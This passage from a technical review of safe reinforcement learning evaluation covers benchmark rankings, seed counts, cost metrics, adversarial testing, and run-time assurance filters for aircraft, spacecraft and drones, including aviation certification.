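Some of the first places mean little. P3O had the best safe return on the hardest level of Lift, but that return was 0.1, and the other safe policies got zero. On Goal, most returns fell from level 1 to level 2, which is supposed to be harder, but those of P3O, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté nearly doubled, to between 61 and 73. These increases look odd, and something besides the algorithms may have differed between the runs. One of P3O's first places and one of FOCOPS's come from these results or from similar ones at level 3.

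The ranking changes again if violations during training count, as they do in Safety Gym's cost rate. Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms this way on the easiest levels. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most violations on every task except Circle. On Velocity, it averaged more than 25 above the limit over the whole of training, although its final policy was safe. PPO-PID had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either had any. A developer might therefore prefer PPO-PID to P3O when training on a real robot, but not necessarily when training in simulation.

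### How much return safety costs

An algorithm can be much safer with only a small loss of return. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of Goal in which PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 targets, while CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31. On average at that level, CRPO earned 9% less return than PPO and incurred a quarter of the safety cost.

In Velocity, where speed earns reward, safe policies give up much of that reward. On the easiest level, PPO earned 5,376 points with an average cost of 1,153, while the best safe policy earned 2,443. On the easiest level of Height, the safety limit doesn't reduce reward, because PPO stays within it without being trained to. Safe algorithms could therefore look good or bad depending on which kind of task a benchmark includes more of.

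The limit also matters. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased return.

All these agents received measurements such as joint angles and distances to hazards. Four of the algorithms also trained on camera images at the easiest level. None of the four, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three tasks, returns were lower and the constrained algorithms did not reliably stay within the limit.

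### Too few seeds

Researchers usually train an algorithm with several random seeds, average the results and report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments.

Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and calculated how wide the interval would have been with fewer. These are its half-widths, averaged over the tasks:

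| Seeds | Half-width, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

If an algorithm averages 30 points over two seeds, its true average could easily be anywhere from 3 to 57. With five seeds, the range is about 23 to 37. Seeds beyond five help less, and on the hardest tasks the half-width of the range is still about 30% with ten seeds.

An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher with only those three runs could not have known that the agreement was chance. The 2019 Safety Gym experiments used three seeds per environment, so small differences between algorithms in those results deserve caution.

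Computing time is one reason for using so few seeds. The full set of CRAX experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent set on Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly a year.

### A setting that reverses a ranking

PPO's clip setting limits how much an update can gain by making an action more or less likely. At 0.3 the limit is a change of about 30% in the action's probability, and at 0.1 it is about 10%. The setting has nothing to do with safety. CRAX's main experiments use 0.3, a default that came from tasks without constraints.

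FOCOPS doesn't use the clip. On the easiest level of Push, Tomilin and colleagues compared it with three algorithms that do, using three seeds and 300 million steps:

| Algorithm | Return with clip 0.3 | Return with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 50.3 (no clip) |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |

FOCOPS dropped from first to last. The average costs all stayed between 24 and 26, so the other algorithms did not gain their extra return by taking more risks.

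The same change closed most or all of FOCOPS's lead on Reach and put the other three algorithms slightly ahead on Goal. Five of FOCOPS's six first places in the main results are on these three tasks, so its high rank may owe a lot to a default setting that held the others back. Tomilin and colleagues tested the setting only on the easiest levels, so the size of its effect on the full ranking is unknown. FOCOPS also improved with a different value for one of its own settings and 500 million steps, earning 71.2 on Push.

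### Three unfair comparisons

CRAX's authors gave every algorithm the same tasks and published the effect of their settings. Many earlier comparisons were less careful. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found three practices that favoured the new method:

1. **Easier starting states.** The safe agent started from a narrower range of states than the ordinary agent it was competing with. On the pendulum, this would mean starting the safe agent near upright and the other one anywhere.
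2. **Recovery from crashes.** After a crash, the simulation went on, so the ordinary agent had to learn what to do next as well as how to perform the task. The safe agent never crashed and could spend all its training on the task.
3. **Unequal tuning.** Researchers tuned the settings of their own method and left the ordinary algorithm at its defaults.

Any one of these three practices can produce a false improvement. Hamilton and colleagues report that almost all the claimed gains disappeared once they corrected for all three. They also found that many papers showed only one training run, which lets researchers pick a good one.

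They make this claim in their introduction without naming the studies or giving figures, so readers can't check how many papers it applies to. But the clip results from CRAX make the third practice easy to believe. Tuning one ordinary setting more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Push, and that gain was larger than the gap between any two of the safe algorithms on Push at the default setting.

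The second practice is sometimes justified. An ordinary agent on a real robot would crash and lose time, and a safety filter that prevents this has a real advantage. The comparison is unfair when the simulator makes the ordinary agent practise a recovery that no real machine could perform.

### What an average cost hides

Even a well-run comparison can rank agents by the wrong quantity. A limit on average cost permits some violations, and even one may be unacceptable for a robot that works near people. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that such cases should aim for zero total cost. They added that lowering an episode's budget towards zero works badly, because an episode can last thousands of steps and the algorithm has trouble working out which actions caused a violation. They preferred to limit the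 expected future cost at every state the agent visits.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) introduces an algorithm for a cost budget of zero, which existing algorithms handle poorly. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier falls only when the average cost is under budget. Cost cannot be negative, so with a budget of zero the multiplier can never fall. CPO uses whole updates to reduce cost whenever the policy is over budget. With a budget of zero, the policy is over budget most of the time, so CPO may never learn the task.

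SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in cost:

required reduction = β × (current cost − lowest cost that one update could reach)

Suppose a policy's cost is 40, and the best single update could reduce it to 32. With β = 0.75, the value used in the experiments, the update must reduce the cost by at least 6 and can otherwise be chosen to increase the return. Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates lead to zero cost, if that is possible, and then to the highest return available at that cost. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the practical algorithm only approximates these updates.

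They also report two measures that an average doesn't show: the share of episodes with no violation, and *safe reward*, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. These are some of their results on the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with the Point robot, averaged over five seeds. CUP is another constrained algorithm, which corrects each update to bring the policy back towards the limit.

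| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |

Ranking the algorithms by return gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by safety. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 is below the usual limit of 25, but the robot still violated the constraint in about one episode in three.

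Average cost and the share of episodes without a violation can also rank two agents' safety differently. In a task where a swimming robot had to obey a speed limit, CUP had the lower average cost (0.14, compared with 0.87 for SB-TRPO), but SB-TRPO had more episodes without a violation (98%, compared with 90% for CUP). SB-TRPO's rare failures must have been long, with a cost of roughly 40 each, while CUP's were more common and very short. SB-TRPO is the better choice if any violation destroys the robot, and CUP is better if violations only cause wear.

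Safe reward has its own weaknesses. It treats a dangerous episode as no worse than one in which the robot stands still, so FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table even though it violated the constraint in two out of three episodes. A violation also improves the score of an agent whose return is negative. To limit the first problem, Wagner and colleagues choose the best safe reward only from algorithms that were safe in at least half their episodes.

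The baselines were at some disadvantage because most were designed for budgets above zero, so Wagner and colleagues tested them again with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the baselines used the extra budget and became much less safe, while their returns barely improved. On the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety fell. The choice of a zero budget therefore doesn't seem to explain why SB-TRPO did well, but no algorithm was both reliable and useful on the hard tasks under either budget. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards that stay on after deployment.

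### Testing against an adversary

An agent that never violates a constraint in a simulator without disturbances may violate one when pushed. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an adversary, a second learned policy that pushes the robot's torso. The adversary receives the agent's chosen action as input and is trained to make the robot fall or break a speed limit. The comparison agents also trained against an adversary.

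Their algorithm, JointSAC, learns two values for each action. A safety value estimates how close the robot will come to failure under the worst push. A second value estimates the return, but the safety value caps it, so a large reward can't compensate for a likely fall.

Rao and colleagues ran 1,500 test episodes on each of 11 tasks, 300 for each of five seeds. JointSAC had the highest return on six tasks, and its average safety cost was never above 0.03 per episode. On the two-legged Walker2D, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than JointSAC (3,963 against 2,870), but its average cost was 0.25, while JointSAC's was zero. PPO-Lagrangian also had a higher return on one speed-limit task, with an average cost of 153.

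The comparison included a simplex safety filter with a learned backup policy. Its costs were also close to zero on most tasks, but its return was lower than JointSAC's on ten of the 11. On the one-legged Hopper, the filter's return was 1,170 and JointSAC's was 3,267. However, the filter corrected a policy that had learned the task without regard to safety. Rao and colleagues did not test policies trained with the filter, which in the robots' touchdown game did much better than policies given a filter after training.

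Several choices make these results a favourable case. Rao and colleagues used five seeds on which the algorithms had reportedly been stable. They tuned JointSAC's safety scale, which sets the height of the ceiling, separately for different robots. They also chose pushes strong enough to be challenging, but any stronger push led to many violations for every algorithm. JointSAC's near-zero cost therefore holds only up to a certain push strength, beyond which its advantage may disappear.

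Changing the safety scale alone can change the ranking. In a small problem that Rao and colleagues solved exactly, without random seeds, JointSAC's method matched the best possible safe policy at a scale of 20,000. At 10,000 it did slightly worse than a simple safety filter, and at 1,000 it did far worse. None of these policies violated the constraint, so they would have tied if only safety had been measured.

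Robustness measured with a learned adversary also depends on how well the adversary was trained. If it fails to find a push that would topple a robot, the robot looks more robust than it is.

### What a fair comparison should measure

Hamilton and colleagues' ablation study is a useful model, because it tested every agent with the filter on and off and reported more than return. Together with the later work, it suggests that a comparison of safe agents should start from equal conditions: the same starting states, the same rules for ending an episode, a similar effort at tuning, and at least five seeds, or ten on difficult tasks. Researchers should then report:

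- **Performance:** the return, and how often the agent completed the task.
- **Violations in the final policy:** the average cost, the share of episodes with no violation, and how bad the worst episodes were. The number of episodes matters too. If 100 independent episodes contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.
- **Violations during training:** the total for the whole process, including any training of the filter or its backup policy.
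- **Performance under disturbance:** the same results for pushes of several strengths, including some strong enough to make each agent fail.
- **Performance with the filter on and off:** both return and violations, for every agent, including those that trained without a filter.
- **The filter's work:** how often it intervened and how much it changed the action. In 2D docking with PPO and an explicit simplex filter, agents trained on corrected actions needed an average correction of 12.8, compared with 0.94 for agents trained with the filter and no punishment. Both groups triggered it more than 200 times per episode, so a count of interventions alone would have hidden most of the difference.

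## What does the gap mean for aircraft, spacecraft and robots?

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning test an agent over a few hundred or a few thousand short episodes, so even a perfect score is far too little evidence that an aircraft is safe enough.

### How much testing would be enough

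If a learned controller with a constant failure rate flies for n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free hours. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) cite a higher estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control systems.

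Thousands of simulator copies that together ran a million times faster than real time could log three billion hours in about four months. But the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulation. It would not include failures caused by an iced-over sensor or an unusually strong gust unless someone had modelled them. At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, events that nobody modelled may account for much of the risk.

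Benchmarks with constraints are still useful because they can rule out a controller. For example, an agent that breaks a speed limit in a third of its simulated episodes is not ready to fly an aircraft.

### Approving the filter instead of the network

With run-time assurance, engineers can avoid the testing problem by verifying the safety filter and backup controller instead of the network. In their tutorial on run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues call this a near-term path to certification.

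A rough calculation shows what the filter has to achieve:

failures per hour = unsafe proposals per hour × probability that the filter misses one

If the network proposes a dangerous action once an hour, the filter can miss no more than one in a billion, but if the network does so once in a thousand hours, the filter can miss one in a million. The quality of the network therefore still matters. An agent that depends on run-time assurance may propose unsafe actions far more often, and would then need a more reliable filter.

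The calculation assumes that the network and the filter fail independently. A faulty position sensor could mislead both at once.

Engineers can make such assumptions explicit with *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what a component will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. For two aircraft in formation, the contract could be that the wingman stays 30 metres away as long as the lead's reported position is accurate to 5 metres and less than a fifth of a second old. Another component must then guarantee the report's accuracy and age. Separate teams can verify the monitor, the backup controller and the sensors, then combine the results.

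The standards body ASTM International has a standard practice for this arrangement, F3269. The 2017 version covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. Under F3269, a complex function such as a neural network can fly the aircraft even if engineers can't assure it to the level that the risk demands. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's state, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the required level of assurance. This is essentially a simplex filter with a backup controller.

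The alternative is to verify the network itself. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that a network-controlled spacecraft, moving in two dimensions, will always dock if it starts within a certain region, and will never arrive too fast. They call the proof state of the art, but add that such methods only work for networks that have few inputs and outputs and control fairly simple systems.

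### What aviation regulators accept so far

Aviation regulators don't yet have a settled method for approving a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its general approach in 2024 in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays fixed once in service, from *learning AI*, which continues to change. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations.

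The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they specify what a system must achieve and leave the design open. Its detailed guidance on software and hardware is not adequate, because it relies on engineers tracing each part of a design back to a requirement. Engineers can explain why an autopilot program contains a particular line of code, but not why a neural network contains a particular weight.

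The FAA wants to begin where a failure would do little harm, such as with small drones, experimental aircraft, and functions whose failure has only minor effects. For now, it works out the conditions for each project with the company. It will use industry standards where it considers them appropriate, so following F3269 would not guarantee approval.

The FAA also says that every retrained version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again. This limits one advantage of run-time assurance, which is that retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof for the filter. The manufacturer would still need evidence about the new network.

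In slides for its research advisory committee, the FAA (2024) lists run-time assurance as part of its work on the safety of AI. More recent research reports suggest that how to certify learned systems is still an open question. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, describes this uncertainty for flight control and collision avoidance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system at the highest assurance level, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. That report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

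The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with a general framework instead of individual projects. Its regulatory proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reinforcement learning will come later. In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present during the operation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

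In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still counts reinforcement learning as an emerging technology and insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It accepts that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That resembles the case for run-time assurance, but the rule covers tools that aviation organisations use, not onboard controllers. A safety filter also verifies less, since it checks whether an action is safe but not whether it does the task well.

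### Finding the constraints for a neural-network autopilot

A gym's designer can choose constraints that are easy to simulate, but engineers working on a real aircraft first have to find out which constraints matter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues did this for Have Leash, the hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft.

They began with five kinds of unacceptable loss, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. Then they identified six hazards that could cause these losses and wrote a safety constraint for each:

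1. Keep a minimum distance from other aircraft and objects.
2. Stay in control.
3. Stay inside the permitted airspace.
4. Avoid manoeuvres violent enough to hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft.
5. Store the test data until someone can retrieve it.
6. Carry out the planned operations.

The safety filter handles only the first and third constraints. A separate monitor on the test aircraft covers much of the second and fourth. It checks quantities such as airspeed, roll rate and load, and gives control to a human safety pilot if any exceeds its limit. A filter on the controls can't enforce the last two constraints, because they are not about the safety of the aircraft's motion.

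The analysis also produced four *soft* constraints, which the filter does not enforce. One is that the wingman should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead flew in the last minute, because the lead's jet wash can damage an aircraft or make it lose control. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it is not. The other three concern staying behind the lead, staying low enough for the safety pilot to see it, and closing in slowly. The plan was to use these constraints in training so that the agent would learn to fly in a way that is safer to test. A cost budget suits a constraint like the one on jet wash, because the total cost grows with the time spent in violation, but it would be a poor way to prevent a collision.

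In the next step, the researchers went through the signals that the aircraft, the pilots and the ground station send each other. For each one, they asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. The lead's position report shows why this matters for run-time assurance:

- If the position is wrong, the wingman may fail to keep its distance. Both aircraft must therefore check that the reported position is plausible.
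- If the report is missing, the wingman must alert the pilots and follow a contingency plan, such as returning to base.
- If the position and speed in a report come from different moments, a prediction based on them will be wrong. The lead must therefore measure them at the same time.
- If the clocks on the two aircraft disagree, the wingman can't tell how old a report is. The crews must set the clocks before take-off and keep them synchronised.

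None of these problems arises in a gym that gives the filter the exact state of both aircraft at every step. The Air Force's aerospace benchmarks include the same formation task, but a filter that works there has been only partly tested.

The proposed flights would compare a network trained with run-time assurance to one trained without it, much as the ablation study did in simulation. They would also test the filter with a scripted controller. The conditions would be favourable, with daylight, good weather and almost no other traffic.

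### A spacecraft with eleven constraints

The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year space autonomy programme combined learned controllers with run-time assurance for spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues list 11 safety constraints, although they give the total as 14 elsewhere. Some are familiar limits on distance and speed, and others protect the spacecraft's equipment. The spacecraft must not point sensitive instruments at the Sun, let its battery run down, overheat or lose contact with the ground.

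One constraint is that the spacecraft must stay on a path that would not lead to a collision if it lost power and drifted. A cost signal that only records collisions would miss a breach, because the spacecraft can breach the constraint while it is far from its target and working normally. To detect the breach, the environment has to simulate the drift from the current state. A series of faults led to a real collision in 2005, when an autonomous spacecraft called DART hit the satellite it was supposed to approach.

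The constraints can also conflict. The orientation that best charges the battery might point a camera at the Sun. The programme's minimal filter therefore searches for an action that satisfies many constraints at once. Some constraints, such as the limit on total fuel, don't fit its mathematics, so a switching filter enforces them. The team also developed a filter that steers the spacecraft into a safe parking orbit around its target, where the spacecraft can stay without using fuel.

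A prototype control panel lets a human operator adjust the limits, rank the constraints and turn some of them off during a mission. This could be useful when plans change, but engineers would have to verify the filter for every setting an operator might choose.

The programme also tested whether the software would run on spacecraft computers, which are often much slower than those on the ground. The networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds per decision, and a system that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each. The tests used commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, but radiation-hardened processors, which survive best in space, are usually slower still. The filter ran faster when the network proposed safe actions, so an agent that depends on run-time assurance may need more computing time.

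The programme's training environments follow the ordinary OpenAI Gym interface. The filters, constraints, control panel and hardware tests were additional work. The mission was hypothetical, and the controllers have not flown in space.

### A controller that works against its filter

A filter can also disturb the controller it protects. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated fixed-wing drone. A conventional controller designed from equations flies the drone. A learned policy corrects for errors in those equations, such as a wrong figure for how strongly the ailerons roll the aircraft. A minimal filter then keeps roll and pitch within 30 degrees and limits how fast the drone can rotate.

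The policy tries to eliminate the mismatch between how the drone moves and how it should move:

mismatch = actual motion − expected motion

If the ailerons are weaker than modeled, the drone rolls too slowly and the policy commands more aileron. A similar mismatch arises when the guidance system commands a 40-degree bank and the filter stops the drone at 30 degrees. The policy again commands more aileron, but the filter blocks it, so the mismatch remains and the correction keeps growing. When the guidance system next commands a gentle turn, the filter stops intervening and the accumulated correction can reach the ailerons.

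In a test with no protection against this effect, the policy's correction parameters rose to their preset limits, which Raguse and colleagues warn could make the drone less stable. They solved the problem by including the filter's correction in the expected motion. When the filter holds the drone at 30 degrees, the expected motion includes that limit, so the policy responds only to errors in the equations. The drone then followed safe commands accurately, and the filter overrode unsafe ones without the policy counteracting it.

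This problem comes from running the policy and filter together, so neither testing the policy alone nor verifying the filter alone would reveal it. The failures in the ablation study, by contrast, appeared when researchers turned the filter off.

The remedy requires the difference between the proposed and executed control at every moment, which a standard gym's `step` command doesn't return. Raguse and colleagues also had to build models of the aircraft and of its expected motion, and an observer that estimates errors in the equations so that the filter can be less cautious. The evidence is still limited to one simulated flight scenario, in which the filter had to intervene at two points.

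The controller is also hard to classify under the FAA's scheme. Its network is fixed before flight, as in learned AI, but the network's output keeps changing the controller's parameters during flight.

### Can engineers add the filter last?

A robotics engineer could reasonably object that gyms don't need constraints or run-time assurance, because researchers already train policies in unconstrained simulators and run them on real robots. They adjust the reward until the robot behaves well, and they randomise the physics so that mass, friction or motor strength varies slightly between training episodes. The policy then has to work across a range of simulated robots, which should include one close to the real robot. If the robot also needs a filter, engineers can add it afterwards, because a filter works with any primary controller.

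The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, supports this view. Its users submit programs over the internet to control a group of small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would be too much work, so the operators put a filter between the programs and the robots to prevent collisions. Users don't have to design their programs around it. But the Robotarium is an easy case because its robots drive on a 12-by-14-foot floor, a motion-capture system tracks them, and their motion is simple enough for engineers to work out the safe set in advance.

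*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, the 2024 drone study, is a harder test with learned policies. A simulated spacecraft had to fly around another one and inspect 99 points on its surface. The reward was

r = 0.1 × points inspected − 0.1 × fuel used

The researchers measured fuel use as the total change in speed that the thrusters produced. The reward had no term for collisions or speeding, and no filter was active during training. They added a minimal filter afterwards and had a drone fly a scaled-down version of the spacecraft's path in a laboratory.

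In the first tests, the network and filter received the state of the simulated spacecraft, and the drone just followed the spacecraft's path. Without the filter, one of the networks inspected almost every point. The filter made this unconstrained policy safer by often intervening to enforce the speed limits. The spacecraft then flew a slightly smaller orbit and used less fuel, but it missed some of the points.

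The researchers then repeated some of the tests with measurements of the drone's real position. The measurements were noisy, and the network's thrust commands became erratic. The drone drifted towards a wall with and without the spacecraft filter, and a separate filter designed for the drone had to prevent a crash. The wall was not among the spacecraft filter's constraints, so the drift was not a failure of that filter. The researchers note that a smaller flight path would have avoided the problem.

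In a third, more worrying test, the researchers replaced the network with a conventional controller designed to steer into the other spacecraft. With simulated data, the filter kept the simulated spacecraft 10 metres away. With real measurements, both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed that limit before settling near it. The 10 metres were the combined radii of the two spacecraft, so even a small breach would mean contact. The researchers suggest using a filter that allows for disturbances.

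In a later summary of these tests, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues said the agent stayed on task and within its constraints despite disturbances. That may be true of the flights with a network, but they left out the collision test.

The study reports one flight per setting, all from the same starting state, so it can't provide a failure rate. It also leaves open the main question about adding a filter after training, because none of the networks had trained with one. The speed limits may have made the missed points unavoidable, or a policy trained with the filter might have found a slow route that covered every point.

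In the experiments described earlier, adding a filter after training helped some docking agents but lowered one policy's win rate in the robots' touchdown game. Engineers can therefore train a policy without constraints and add a filter later, but they need to test the two together before relying on them.

Randomised physics doesn't remove the need for constraints either. It prepares a policy for uncertainty about the robot and its surroundings, but it doesn't specify what the robot must never do. A policy rewarded for driving fast near people will learn to do so on every floor surface used in training.

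### When run-time assurance is the wrong choice

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller would do, or when testing or exhaustive analysis can give enough confidence in the primary controller. The docking network with proven properties might meet the second condition. They also say a filter may be an unnecessary complication if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. A filter adds cost, more evidence for the regulator to review, and another target for a cyberattack.

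A filter also needs a safe fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a *recovery controller*, which gets the system out of danger and hands control back, from a *reversionary controller*, which takes over for the rest of the task. If a network on an airliner keeps outputting dangerous actions, a recovery controller can prevent each accident, but the aircraft still needs a reversionary controller or a pilot to land it. Without either, a filter that prevents collisions isn't enough to make the network safe to use.

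A filter also can't enforce a constraint that nobody can write down. The analysis for Have Leash lists an unexpected manoeuvre by the wingman as a possible cause of an accident. The lead pilot's expectations depend on training, the flight plan and recent radio calls, and engineers can't easily calculate them from the positions and speeds of the aircraft. They can limit sudden accelerations instead, but a smooth turn in the wrong direction would still pass the check.

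The filter also needs adequate sensors and an accurate model. If these are very unreliable, the safety margin needed to cover the errors may prevent the robot from doing its job. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues rely on the contingency plan instead of the filter when a wingman loses track of the lead.
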